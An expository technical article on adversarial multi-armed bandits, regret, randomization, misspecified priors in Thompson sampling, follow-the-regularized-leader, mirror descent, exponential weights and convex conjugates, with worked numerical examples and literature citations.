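# Adversarial Bandits, Online Convex Optimization and Infra-Bayesian Decision Rules

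## What does it mean to learn well when the rewards can be anything?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and collects a reward, aiming for the largest total over many rounds. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler faces a row of them and does not know which pays best. Statisticians usually assume that each machine pays out at random at a fixed rate. In the adversarial version, the rewards can be any sequence of numbers, including one an opponent chose to hurt the learner. This problem belongs to a wider field, online convex optimization, in which the learner picks a point from a convex set in each round and then incurs a loss given by a convex function. Infra-Bayesian decision rules are a newer, related approach. Like Bayesian rules, they use a prior over hypotheses, but a hypothesis may leave some probabilities unspecified, and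 each hypothesis is scored by its worst case.

### The game

A learner chooses among K options, called arms, in each of T rounds. In round t the environment fixes a reward xₜ(a) between 0 and 1 for every arm a. The learner picks an arm Aₜ without knowing these rewards and receives xₜ(Aₜ). Much of the literature uses losses instead, where a loss is 1 minus the reward.

After playing an arm, a learner with full information sees the rewards of all K arms, while a learner with bandit feedback sees only the reward of the arm it played. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the stock market as an example of full information, since someone who puts a dollar into one stock each morning can read the prices of all the stocks in the evening. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) gives a bandit example, in which a sender chooses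 a route for each packet through a network and learns only how well that route performed. A bandit learner therefore has to play some arms that look poor in order to learn about them.

The oldest assumption is that each arm a has a fixed distribution with mean μ(a), unknown to the learner, and that every reward is an independent draw from it. A Bayesian learner also has a prior, a probability distribution over what those distributions might be, and judges itself by its average performance under that prior. The adversarial model assumes only that the rewards stay between 0 and 1. The "adversary" is whatever produces the rewards, and it need not be hostile or even an agent.

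An oblivious adversary fixes the whole table of rewards, T rows by K columns, before round 1. An adaptive adversary may set each row in response to the arms the learner has already played. In one of Slivkins's examples of an adaptive adversary, a website changes its layout, and its users get used to the new design and from then on dislike the old one.

### Regret

Total reward is a poor yardstick here, since an environment that pays 0 on everything defeats every learner. So the theory measures a shortfall against a benchmark. Write π for the learner's strategy and x for the reward table. The hindsight regret is

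R(π, x) = maxₐ Σₜ xₜ(a) − Σₜ xₜ(Aₜ),

the reward of the best single arm over the whole sequence minus the reward that the learner obtained. If the learner randomizes, one takes the expectation over its random choices. A learner does well if this number grows more slowly than T, because its average loss per round against the best arm then goes to zero.

Bayesian regret averages the same quantity over a prior P. Each hypothesis θ is a probability distribution over reward tables, and

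BR(π, P) = E[R(π, x)], where θ comes from P and x comes from θ.

Many Bayesian papers use a slightly weaker benchmark, the best arm in foresight, which is the arm with the highest expected total given θ. This benchmark differs from the best arm in hindsight even in tiny cases. For example, if the arms are two fair coins and there are two rounds, either arm has an expected total of 1, so every learner has zero foresight regret. But the luckier arm has an average total of 1.375, so every learner has an expected hindsight regret of 0.375. This gap is due entirely to luck and grows like √T over T rounds.

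Minimax regret has no prior in it:

M(T) = min over π of max over x of E[R(π, x)].

Minimax regret is the smallest regret that any learner can guarantee against every table. Worst-case guarantees are attractive because they also hold under every prior. Bayesian regret is an average over tables, so a learner whose regret is at most B on every table also has Bayesian regret of at most B, whatever the prior. However, B may be larger than the regret a learner with a good prior could achieve.

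The learner is compared with one fixed arm because no learner can keep up with the best arm of each round on every table of rewards. Suppose that in each round the environment picks one arm uniformly at random, gives it reward 1 and gives the rest 0. Always choosing the best arm would earn T, but any learner earns T/K on average, even with full information, because past picks don't help predict the next one. So for any learner, there is some table on which it falls short by at least T(1 − 1/K). Cesa-Bianchi (2002), in *Multiarmed Bandits in the Worst Case*, calls the attempt to bound regret against all sequences of arms at once "clearly hopeless". On the same random tables, the learner stays much closer to the best fixed arm, because each arm also earns about T/K, and for a given K the learner trails the best one by an amount of order √T.

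A compromise is to compete with sequences of arms that change only a limited number of times. Auer and colleagues define the hardness of a sequence as one plus the number of times it changes arm. For an S known to the learner in advance, they prove a regret bound of order √(SKT ln(KT)) against every sequence of hardness at most S. The bound necessarily becomes trivial as S approaches T.

A learner can have low regret against the best fixed arm and still earn much less than it could have. If one arm gives a reward of 1 only in odd rounds and the other only in even rounds, either arm alone earns T/2 over T rounds. A learner that earns T/2 therefore has zero regret, although alternating between the arms would have earned T.

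Against an adaptive adversary, a learner can have zero hindsight regret and still do badly. Suppose the environment pays 1 on every arm forever if the learner's first move is arm 1, and 0 on every arm forever otherwise. A learner that starts with arm 2 earns nothing, but its hindsight regret is zero because every arm earned nothing on the rewards that actually occurred. Slivkins calls the benchmark for hindsight regret the "best-observed arm" and concedes that guarantees against it are not always satisfactory. He keeps it because it is meaningful when the learner's moves hardly affect the best arm's total, and because results about repeated games need it. Infra-Bayesian work mostly uses maximin regret instead, which compares the learner's reward with the reward that the best arm can guarantee.

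### Why the learner must randomize

If the learner is deterministic, its past observations determine its next move, so the environment can predict it. In every round, the environment can then assign reward 0 to the arm the learner will play and 1 to every other arm. Over T rounds, the learner earns nothing, while the rewards of the K arms sum to T(K − 1). The average arm therefore earns T(1 − 1/K), and the best arm earns at least that much, so the regret is at least T(1 − 1/K), or T/2 with two arms.

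The proof needs neither an adaptive adversary nor bandit feedback. Because the learner's rule is fixed, an adversary who knows it can simulate the whole game and write down the reward table before round 1. Seeing all the rewards after each round does not help the learner, because the simulation can include that feedback too.

A rule that does well on random rewards can earn nothing when the rewards can be anything. Under full information, the learner could always play the arm with the highest total so far, and arm 1 in a tie. If the rewards are independent draws from fixed distributions, Slivkins gives this rule's regret as order √(T log(KT)). But suppose there are two arms, and their rewards are (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and so on. In round 1 the totals tie, so the learner plays arm 1 and gets 0. Arm 2 now leads, so the learner plays it in round 2, when its reward is 0. The totals tie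 again, and the pattern repeats. After T rounds the learner has earned nothing, while each arm has a total of T/2.

Randomizing defeats the attack. The environment may know the learner's program and the probabilities it is about to use, but not which arm it will draw in the current round. With two arms and a single round, a learner that commits to one arm can have a regret of 1, whereas one that flips a fair coin has an expected regret of at most 1/2. Over many rounds, a fair coin is not enough. If arm 1 always gives a reward of 1 and arm 2 always gives 0, the coin-flipper's expected regret over T rounds is T/2. So the probabilities have to respond to past rewards, but gradually enough that the environment cannot exploit the next shift. EXP3, the standard algorithm for bandit feedback, does this using estimates of the rewards it did not see.

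### Priors, posteriors and realizability

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over hypotheses. After each observation, it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives the posterior. The update is simple for arms that pay 0 or 1. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives each arm's unknown success rate an independent beta prior. A Beta(α, β) distribution has mean α/(α + β) (*Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, 2011). A success raises α by 1 and a failure raises β by 1. The usual starting point is Beta(1, 1), the uniform distribution. Thompson sampling draws one success rate per arm from the posterior and plays the arm with the highest draw.

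All of this depends on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. An example from Slivkins shows how much this assumption can help. In each round, a learner must predict yes or no with the help of K experts, one of whom never errs. The learner follows the majority of the experts who have made no mistakes so far. Whenever the learner errs, at least half of the remaining experts were wrong and drop out, so it makes at most log₂ K mistakes, however long the game. With a thousand experts, that is at most nine. But if no expert is perfect, all of them eventually drop out and the learner has no one left to follow.

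A similar calculation works for bandits with fixed rates, because regret under any one hypothesis cannot be negative on average. If the true hypothesis has prior probability w, it contributes w times its own regret to the Bayesian regret, so the regret in the true environment is at most the Bayesian regret divided by w. The bound is weak when w is tiny, and there is no bound when w is 0.

As an example with w = 0, suppose two arms each give a reward of 0 or 1, and the learner assumes each arm has a fixed rate, with an independent Beta(1, 1) prior over it. Arm 1 actually gives 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds, while arm 2 gives 0 in rounds 1 to 8 and 1 in every later round. The learner tries arm 1 four times, then arm 2 four times, and from round 9 it plays the arm with the higher posterior mean.

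| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards seen in rounds 1 to 8 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Posterior after round 8 | Beta(3, 3) | Beta(1, 5) |
| Posterior mean | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Total reward if played in all of 100 rounds | 50 | 92 |

The learner settles on arm 1, because arm 1's posterior mean never falls below 1/2 while arm 2's stays at 1/6 for lack of new data. After 100 rounds it has earned 48, while playing only arm 2 would have earned 92, and the learner's regret keeps growing by half a unit per round. The learner updates correctly, since four failures are good evidence against arm 2 if its success rate never changes, and that rate is constant under every hypothesis in the prior.

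Replacing the greedy choice with Thompson sampling would help on this sequence. At round 9 it has a 1 in 12 chance of trying arm 2 again, and it would soon detect the change. But if the opening phase has twenty pulls of each arm instead of four, with the same pattern of rewards, that chance falls to roughly 1 in 12,000, and it shrinks further as arm 1's record gets longer.

A richer prior that allows for one change of rate would handle this sequence but would fail on some other sequence. Even the widest possible prior doesn't solve the problem. A uniform prior over all tables of zeros and ones includes every such environment, but under it each unseen reward is a fair coin toss whatever came before, so the learner never learns anything.

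Published results on wrong priors support this, and some require no change of rate. In an example in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024), safe arms have an average reward of 1/2 and a risky arm may have one of 3/4, but the learner's prior gives each risky arm only a 1/T² chance of being that good. Thompson sampling then has a chance of order 1/T of ever trying a risky arm in the whole game, so whenever a good one exists, the learner loses about 1/4 per round. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) also locates the danger in priors that make the truly best arm too unlikely to be best. *On Frequentist Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (2020) treats rewards that depend linearly on d features of an arm, and shows that with a wrong prior, or merely the wrong noise distribution, regret can grow in proportion to T up to a time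 exponential in d.

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyzes the long-run behavior of two-arm Thompson sampling when the truth lies outside the model. Sometimes the learner's beliefs still converge correctly and regret vanishes. In the case the paper labels self-confirming, the beliefs can converge to either of two limits, depending on chance.

So a fixed-rate prior can fail badly, but it does not always fail. *Thompson Sampling for Adversarial Bit Prediction* (2019) lets an adversary choose an arbitrary string of bits, which the learner must predict one by one. Thompson sampling with a Beta(1, 1) prior has regret of order √T at most, even when no fixed rate describes the string. It probably helps that the algorithm randomizes and that the learner always finds out what the other guess would have earned. Under bandit feedback, the learner does not find this out.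 In his thesis, Zimmert constructs adversarial environments in which both Thompson sampling and UCB1, a standard deterministic algorithm for fixed rates, have almost linear regret.

### From the rigged casino to the journal version

Robbins posed the bandit problem in 1952, and for four decades nearly all work on it assumed some statistical model of the rewards. The high point of that work was Lai and Robbins's 1985 result that, with fixed distributions, regret need only grow like ln T. In *Gambling in a rigged casino*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1995) made no statistical assumptions and let an adversary with unlimited computing power choose the rewards. They built on the full-information algorithm Hedge, which two of them, Freund and Schapire, had developed. The paper proved a regret bound of order T^(2/3) (K ln K)^(1/3) for the first version of EXP3, and showed that no learner can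 guarantee regret below order √(KT). The 2002 journal version closed most of the gap, with an upper bound of 2.63 √(TK ln K) and a lower bound of √(KT)/20 once T is at least K. For ten arms and a million rounds, the 1995 upper bound on regret is about 68,000 and the 2002 upper bound is about 12,600.

The √T lower bound does not contradict Lai and Robbins, who hold the distributions fixed as T grows, whereas here the environment can depend on T. One arm, picked at random, gives a reward slightly more often than the others, by a margin of order √(K/T). That margin is too small to detect reliably in T rounds, and a learner that misses the better arm for most of the game loses about T times the margin in reward, which is √(KT). Auer and colleagues stress that the two rates differ because of this order of quantifiers, not because the rewards are adversarial, since the rewards in their lower bound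 are independent draws.

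## How do follow-the-regularized-leader and mirror descent limit regret when every loss is seen?

Follow-the-regularized-leader and mirror descent control how fast a learner's probabilities respond to past losses. They come from online convex optimization and apply to choosing among K arms because the probability distributions over the arms form a convex set. We assume full information and write ℓₜ(a) = 1 − xₜ(a) for the loss of arm a in round t.

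### Online convex optimization

A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line joining two points on the graph. In each round t, the learner picks a point pₜ from a convex set V. The environment then reveals a convex loss function fₜ, and the learner loses fₜ(pₜ). The regret against a fixed point u is

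Σₜ fₜ(pₜ) − Σₜ fₜ(u),

and a good learner keeps it small for every u in V.

The losses need a bounded scale. Hazan (2019) points out in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* that otherwise the environment could make the losses of round 1 huge and shrink the scale in every later round, so that the learner never recovers from its first mistake. His examples of online convex optimization include spam filtering, where the learner's point is a list of word weights and each labeled email supplies a loss function, and choosing a route through a network. A network can have exponentially many routes, too many to treat each as an arm. Hazan instead takes V to be the set of flows, each described by one number per link, and the expected length of the trip is a linear function of the flow.

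The framework also covers ordinary optimization. If the loss function is the same f in every round, the loss at the average of the learner's points is within regret/T of the minimum of f, because f is convex. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (Lattimore, 2024) uses this conversion in the harder setting where the learner sees only a noisy value of f at the point it chose.

For arms, V is the probability simplex, the set of all vectors of K nonnegative numbers that sum to 1. Each corner of the simplex puts all the probability on one arm. The loss function is

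fₜ(p) = ℓₜ·p = Σₐ p(a) ℓₜ(a),

the expected loss of a learner that draws its arm from p. This function is linear, and a linear function on the simplex always has a minimum at a corner. So the best fixed mixture is no better than the best single arm, and the regret here is the expected hindsight regret. The learner can compute pₜ by a deterministic rule and randomize only when it draws the arm.

Linear losses turn out to be the only case that the theory needs. A convex function lies above each of its tangents, so if g is the gradient of f at p, then for every u

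f(u) ≥ f(p) + g·(u − p), which rearranges to f(p) − f(u) ≤ g·(p − u).

Let gₜ be the gradient of fₜ at pₜ. The total regret on the convex losses fₜ is at most the total regret on the linear losses gₜ·p. An algorithm that limits regret on every sequence of linear losses therefore also limits it on every sequence of convex losses, if it is given their gradients. Where a loss has a kink, as |p − y| does at p = y, the slope of any line that touches the graph there and never rises above it can replace the gradient. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019, current version 2026) credits Gordon (1999) with this reduction to linear losses.

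The reduction to linear losses can overstate regret. Suppose the learner guesses 0.8, the right answer is 0.3, and the loss is the squared error. The learner loses 0.25 more than a perfect guess would. The gradient at 0.8 is 1, so the regret under the linear loss is 0.5.

### Following the leader

Follow-the-leader plays the point with the smallest total loss so far. With arms, it is the rule that earned nothing on alternating rewards, where the totals kept tying. It does almost as badly without ties, when two arms have the losses (0.5, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and so on:

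| Round | Totals before the round | Leader | Losses in the round | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5, 0 | arm 2 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5, 1 | arm 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5, 1 | arm 2 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5, 2 | arm 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |

From round 2 on, the learner loses 1 in every round. Over 100 rounds it loses at least 99, while arm 1 loses 49.5 and arm 2 loses 50. Breaking ties differently would not help, because the half point in round 1 keeps the totals from ever tying again. Allowing mixtures would not help either, because a linear function has its minimum at a corner, so the rule still jumps from one corner to the other.

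Follow-the-leader has low regret on some other losses. In Orabona's opening example, the environment picks a number yₜ between 0 and 1 in each round, the learner guesses it, and the loss is the squared error. Follow-the-leader guesses the average of the past numbers. Its regret over T rounds is at most 4 + 4 ln T, or about 41 for 10,000 rounds, even if the environment picks each number after seeing the guess.

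A lemma that Orabona traces to Hannan in 1957 accounts for the difference. Write uₜ for the leader after t rounds. Follow-the-leader plays uₜ₋₁ in round t. Now imagine a learner with one round of foresight, who plays uₜ in round t. The lemma is that this learner has no positive regret. To prove it by induction, suppose that over the first T − 1 rounds the foresighted learner does at least as well as every fixed point. Then in particular it does at least as well as u_T. In round T it plays u_T itself, so over all T rounds it still does at least as well as u_T, which is the best fixed point. It follows that the regret of follow-the-leader is at most

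Σₜ [fₜ(uₜ₋₁) − fₜ(uₜ)],

the extra loss from always being one step behind. In the guessing game the leader is an average of t numbers and moves by at most 1/t in round t, and these steps add up to roughly ln T. With the two arms above, the leader crosses the whole simplex in every round, and each crossing costs 1.

### Two ways to slow the learner down

Follow-the-regularized-leader adds a convex function F, the regularizer, to the past losses:

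pₜ₊₁ = the p in V that minimizes (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₜ)·p + F(p)/η.

F typically has its minimum at a neutral point, such as the uniform distribution. Moving away from that point adds to the penalty F/η, so the learner puts most of its weight on one arm only when that arm's lead is large. The penalty weakens as η grows, and the rule approaches follow-the-leader. As η shrinks toward 0, the learner stays at the neutral point regardless of the losses.

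Mirror descent keeps only the latest loss and a measure of distance from the current point:

pₜ₊₁ = the p in V that minimizes ℓₜ·p + D_F(p, pₜ)/η.

Here D_F is the Bregman divergence of F, the height of F at p above the tangent to F at q:

D_F(p, q) = F(p) − F(q) − ∇F(q)·(p − q).

The Bregman divergence is never negative, and if F is strictly convex, meaning that its graph contains no straight pieces, it is zero only when p = q. For F(p) = ½‖p‖², half the squared length of p, the divergence is ½‖p − q‖², half the squared distance between p and q. For negative entropy, F(p) = Σₐ p(a) ln p(a), it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence Σₐ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)) for distributions p and q. The divergence is usually not symmetric. For example, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.37 when p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5), and 0.51 when they are swapped.

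The two algorithms give identical points if η is constant, mirror descent starts at the minimum of F, and no point touches an edge of V. When V has no constraints, setting the slope of the mirror descent objective to zero gives ∇F(pₜ₊₁) = ∇F(pₜ) − ηℓₜ. Adding these equations over the rounds gives ∇F(pₜ₊₁) = ∇F(p₁) − η(ℓ₁ + … + ℓₜ), which is the condition for the minimum in follow-the-regularized-leader. The requirement that probabilities sum to 1 only adds a common constant to every coordinate, so the argument still holds inside the simplex. Negative entropy keeps the points inside because its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches 0.

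The two algorithms can behave differently at the edge of V. Suppose V is the interval from −1 to 1, with F(p) = ½p², η = 1, a start at 0, and slopes of −1 in rounds 1 to 3 and +1 afterwards. Both algorithms move to 1 after round 1 and stay there through round 4. Mirror descent then moves to 0, because it updates from its current point and has discarded the parts of earlier steps that went past the edge. Follow-the-regularized-leader uses the sum of all past slopes, which is −3 after round 3, so it stays at 1 for two more rounds and reaches 0 only after round 6, when the sum is back to 0. Hazan discusses a "lazy" version of mirror descent that keeps this running total and coincides with follow-the-regularized-leader.

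The two methods also differ when the learning rate falls over time. Mirror descent weights each loss by the learning rate when it arrived, so early losses count for more. Follow-the-regularized-leader applies the current rate to all past losses equally. According to Orabona, gradient descent with a falling rate can fail when V is unbounded, and he recommends follow-the-regularized-leader as one remedy.

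Hazan's *Lecture Notes* (2019) credit Kalai and Vempala with the name "follow-the-leader". Some of the literature, including Hazan's book, abbreviates the regularized version as RFTL instead of FTRL.

### The regret bound

Let R be the range of F, its maximum minus its minimum over V. Both algorithms satisfy

regret ≤ R/η + ηG²T/2,

where G measures how large a single loss vector can be. The proof for follow-the-regularized-leader refines the foresight argument above. Write

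Cₜ(p) = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₜ)·p + F(p)/η

for the function that pₜ₊₁ minimizes, so that p₁ minimizes C₀ = F/η.

1. Moving away from a minimum costs something. Since Cₜ₋₁ is F/η plus a linear function, its height above its own tangent is D_F/η. At the minimum pₜ the tangent does not slope down toward any point of V. Hence Cₜ₋₁(q) ≥ Cₜ₋₁(pₜ) + D_F(q, pₜ)/η for every q in V.

2. Set q = pₜ₊₁ and add ℓₜ·pₜ₊₁ to both sides. The left side becomes Cₜ(pₜ₊₁), so the minimum of the objective rises in round t by at least ℓₜ·pₜ₊₁ + D_F(pₜ₊₁, pₜ)/η.

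3. Add up these rises. After T rounds the minimum is at least F(p₁)/η + Σₜ [ℓₜ·pₜ₊₁ + D_F(pₜ₊₁, pₜ)/η].

4. The minimum is also at most the value of C_T at any fixed u, which is Σₜ ℓₜ·u + F(u)/η.

Combining steps 3 and 4 and adding Σₜ ℓₜ·pₜ to both sides gives

Σₜ ℓₜ·(pₜ − u) ≤ [F(u) − F(p₁)]/η + Σₜ [ℓₜ·(pₜ − pₜ₊₁) − D_F(pₜ₊₁, pₜ)/η].

The left side is the regret against u, and the fraction is at most R/η. We now limit the bracket for each round. Suppose a norm ‖·‖, which measures the length of a move, satisfies D_F(p, q) ≥ ½‖p − q‖². This condition, called strong convexity, means that F curves upward by some minimum amount in every direction. Let G be the most that any loss vector can change the learner's loss per unit of movement. If the learner moves a distance r, the bracket is at most Gr − r²/(2η), which is largest at r = ηG, where it equals ηG²/2. Adding these limits over the T rounds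 completes the proof.

For mirror descent, Orabona proves a similar inequality round by round:

ℓₜ·(pₜ − u) ≤ [D_F(u, pₜ) − D_F(u, pₜ₊₁)]/η + [ℓₜ·(pₜ − pₜ₊₁) − D_F(pₜ₊₁, pₜ)/η].

In the sum over t, the divergences to u cancel in pairs, leaving only D_F(u, p₁)/η from the start and a negative term from the end. If p₁ minimizes F, then D_F(u, p₁) is at most F(u) − F(p₁). The bracket is the same as before, so the same bound follows.

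The range term R/η accounts for the regret from moving from the neutral start to the best point. With a small η, the learner needs a long record of losses before it commits, and it plays worse arms in the meantime. The stability term ηG²T/2 accounts for the regret from choosing pₜ before seeing ℓₜ. If the learner could see ℓₜ first and play pₜ₊₁ in round t, its regret would be at most R/η by steps 3 and 4. *Connections Between Mirror Descent, Thompson Sampling and the Information Ratio* (Zimmert and Lattimore, 2019) states the bound in the same two parts for learners that see less than the full loss vector.

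The best η makes the two terms equal:

η = √(2R/T)/G, which gives regret ≤ G√(2RT).

The bound grows like √T and isn't very sensitive to the learning rate η. Using double or half the best η raises the bound by 25 percent, though being off by a factor of 10 makes it about five times as large.

Choosing η this way requires knowing T and the size of the losses. Converting the losses from dollars to cents, for example, multiplies them by 100, so η must be divided by 100 to keep the learner's behavior the same.

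When T is unknown, gradient descent on a bounded set can use a learning rate proportional to 1/√t in round t, which gives a regret bound at most 1.5 times the one for a known T. Orabona also describes schedules that divide by the size of the gradients seen so far, which give a smaller bound when the losses are mild. He stresses that no learner can set the ideal rate in advance, since it depends on future gradients, which the environment may choose after seeing the rate.

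### Squared distance gives gradient descent

With F(p) = ½‖p‖², mirror descent minimizes ηℓₜ·p + ½‖p − pₜ‖². Completing the square turns this into ½‖p − (pₜ − ηℓₜ)‖² plus a constant. So the learner steps against the loss vector to pₜ − ηℓₜ, then moves to the nearest point of V if that point is outside V. For general convex losses, the gradient gₜ replaces ℓₜ. This is projected online gradient descent, and Orabona credits Zinkevich (2003) with both the algorithm and the name "online convex optimization".

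Let W be the largest distance between two points of V, and let G be the largest length of a gradient. Measuring F from the starting point, as ½‖p − p₁‖², gives a range of at most W²/2. With η = W/(G√T), the bound becomes

regret ≤ WG√T.

In the guessing game, W = 1 and the slope of the squared error is at most 2, so the regret bound over 10,000 rounds is 200. Follow-the-leader guarantees regret of at most 41 in the same game. Replacing the squared error with its tangent discards the curvature that keeps the leader stable. Orabona later recovers logarithmic regret for gradient descent by lowering the learning rate faster when the losses curve enough.

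### Entropy gives exponential weights

Take F(p) = Σₐ p(a) ln p(a) on the simplex, and write L(a) for the total loss of arm a so far. At the minimum of L·p + F(p)/η, shifting a little probability from one arm to another must not change the objective, so L(a) + (ln p(a))/η has the same value for every arm. Solving for p(a) and rescaling gives

pₜ₊₁(a) = exp(−ηL(a)) / Σ_b exp(−ηL(b)).

This is exponential weights, essentially the Hedge algorithm. It multiplies each arm's probability by exp(−ηℓₜ(a)) and rescales, an update with the same form as Bayes' rule. Every probability stays above 0, so follow-the-regularized-leader and mirror descent produce the same probabilities.

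The table shows the effect of η with two arms and 100 rounds. The first loss sequence is the one on which follow-the-leader fails. In the second, arm 1 always has loss 0 and arm 2 always has loss 1.

| Learning rate η | Regret when the arms alternate | Regret when arm 1 is always better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always a fair coin) | 0.25 | 50 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 28.5 |
| 0.235 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 23.1 | 0.6 |
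| ∞ (follow-the-leader, coin toss in a tie) | 49.75 | 0.5 |

At low learning rates the learner settles on the better arm too slowly, and at high rates it follows the alternating losses too closely. The middle rate minimizes the regret bound and guarantees a regret of at most 5.9 on every sequence of this length.

To get that guarantee, we compute R and G for negative entropy. Negative entropy ranges from −ln K at the uniform distribution to 0 at the corners, so R = ln K. For the norm, we use the sum of the absolute changes in probability. By Pinsker's inequality, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is at least half the square of this sum, so the condition in the proof holds. With this norm, G is the largest absolute loss of any single arm.

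Losses in [0,1] give G = 1, but one can do better. Adding the same constant to every arm's loss in a round changes neither the update nor the regret, because probabilities always sum to 1. Subtracting 1/2 from every loss therefore costs nothing and gives G = 1/2. The bound is then (ln K)/η + ηT/8, and the best rate, η = √(8 ln K / T), yields

regret ≤ √((T/2) ln K).

### Why the two bounds differ

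For T = 10,000 rounds and K = 10 arms, the regret bound for exponential weights is about 107. The bound for gradient descent on the same simplex is WG√T, where W = √2 is the distance between two corners and G = √10 is the length of a loss vector with a 1 for every arm. This comes to about 447.

Much of the gap between 447 and 107 comes from different assumptions behind the two bounds rather than from entropy. The bound of 447 holds for gradient descent from any starting point, even the wrong corner, and is computed without subtracting 1/2 from the losses. With a uniform start, the distance to a corner is √(1 − 1/K), and after the subtraction no loss vector is longer than √K/2. The bound for gradient descent then becomes ½√((K − 1)T), which is 150. Without the subtraction, the bound for exponential weights would be about 215. When both algorithms start uniformly and use the subtraction, their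 bounds differ by a factor of 1.4 at ten arms.

The remaining difference comes from the geometry of the simplex, and it grows with the number of arms. For squared distance, the range of F is at most 1/2 however many arms there are, but G² is K/4 because the squared length of a loss vector is a sum over the arms. For entropy, the range is larger, at ln K, but G² stays at 1/4. So with entropy the range term grows slowly with K, and the stability term doesn't grow with K at all. With few arms, entropy does worse than squared distance, as the table for T = 10,000 shows.

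| Arms | Gradient descent, ½√((K − 1)T) | Exponential weights, √((T/2) ln K) | Regret forced by fair coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 59 | about 28 |
| 10 | 150 | 107 | about 77 |
| 100 | 497 | 152 | about 125 |
| 1,000 | 1,580 | 186 | about 162 |

In the last column, every arm's loss in every round is an independent fair coin toss. Any learner then loses T/2 on average, and the column shows how much less the best of the K arms loses on average. Some sequence of losses must produce at least this average regret, so no algorithm can guarantee less. The guarantee for exponential weights is fairly close to this limit when there are many arms. The figures for gradient descent are upper bounds, and its regret on a given sequence may be much smaller.

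Orabona notes that no algorithm can improve on WG√T by more than a constant factor when V is bounded and the losses may be any vectors of length up to G. The better bound for exponential weights is compatible with this because it applies to losses in [0,1]. If an environment could use any loss vector of length √10, it could toss a coin each round to decide which of two arms gets a loss of √5 and which gets −√5. Over 10,000 rounds, the better of these two arms would beat any learner by about 178 on average. When the losses must lie in [0,1], the only vector of that length gives all ten arms a loss of 1, so it doesn't favor any arm.

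A single update also shows the difference. Suppose the learner has probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the losses are (0, 1, 0), and η = 0.1. Gradient descent steps to (0.98, −0.09, 0.01), and the nearest point of the simplex is (0.985, 0, 0.015). Arm 2's probability drops to zero after one bad round, and arm 3 becomes 50% more likely, although its loss was the same as arm 1's. Exponential weights cuts arm 2 from 0.01 to about 0.009 and leaves the others almost unchanged. The same absolute change matters far more for an unlikely arm, and entropy accounts for this because it curves most steeply where probabilities are small.

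One can build this into the bound itself. In the proof, the bracket for each round contains ℓₜ·(pₜ − pₜ₊₁) − D_F(pₜ₊₁, pₜ)/η. For entropy, one can replace pₜ₊₁ by whichever nonnegative vector makes this expression largest, without requiring the entries to sum to 1. That vector has entries pₜ(a) exp(−ηℓₜ(a)), and substituting it shows that for nonnegative losses the bracket is at most

(η/2) Σₐ pₜ(a) ℓₜ(a)².

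Each arm's squared loss now counts in proportion to the probability of playing it. Orabona, like Zimmert and Lattimore, proves a general version for other regularizers, in which the curvature of F near pₜ determines the weights on the squared losses.

The sharper form is most useful when some arm is very good. Losses in [0,1] are at least as large as their squares, so the probability-weighted sum of squared losses is at most the learner's expected loss in that round. Taking η = 1 then shows that the learner's total expected loss is at most twice that of the best arm plus 2 ln K, for any T. In the prediction game with a thousand experts, exponential weights makes at most 13.8 mistakes on average if one expert is perfect, while following the majority makes at most nine. Unlike the majority rule, exponential weights also works when no expert is perfect, making at most 23.8 mistakes on average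 if the best expert makes five. Weighting by probability also limits the stability term when the learner must work with estimated losses, which can be very large for arms it rarely plays.

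## How do convex duality and Bayes' rule appear in these algorithms?

The exponential weights update has the same form as Bayes' rule because both minimize an expected loss plus a Kullback-Leibler divergence from a prior. Convex duality gives the solution in closed form.

### The convex conjugate

The convex conjugate of a function F is

F*(θ) = max over x of [θ·x − F(x)],

the largest gap between the linear function with slope θ and F. Take F(x) = ½x² on the real line and θ = 3. The gap 3x − ½x² is largest at x = 3, where it equals 4.5, so F*(3) = 4.5. The same calculation for other slopes gives F*(θ) = ½θ².

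The tangent to F(x) = ½x² at x = 3 has slope 3 and crosses the vertical axis at −4.5, which is −F*(3). In general, the tangent with slope θ crosses the axis at −F*(θ). Orabona shows that a convex function is the maximum of all its tangents, apart from technical conditions at the edge of its domain. So taking the conjugate of F* gives F back.

If x is restricted to the interval from −1 to 1, F*(θ) is unchanged for slopes θ in that range. For steeper slopes, the largest gap is at an endpoint of the interval, and F*(θ) = |θ| − ½.

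The slope of F* at θ is the x that attains the maximum. If θ rises by a small amount h, the gap at the current x rises by hx, and moving to the new best x adds only a term of order h². On the interval, the slope of F* is therefore θ when θ lies between −1 and 1, −1 when θ is below −1, and 1 when θ is above 1.

### A running total of losses

Write L = ℓ₁ + … + ℓₜ for the vector of total losses. Follow-the-regularized-leader minimizes L·p + F(p)/η over V. Multiplying this by −η turns the task into maximizing (−ηL)·p − F(p), which is the definition of the conjugate at θ = −ηL, with the maximum taken over V. Hence

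pₜ₊₁ = ∇F*(−ηL),

and the minimum of the objective is −F*(−ηL)/η. The algorithm only has to store −ηL. Each round adds −ηℓₜ to this vector, and the gradient of F* converts the result into a point of V.

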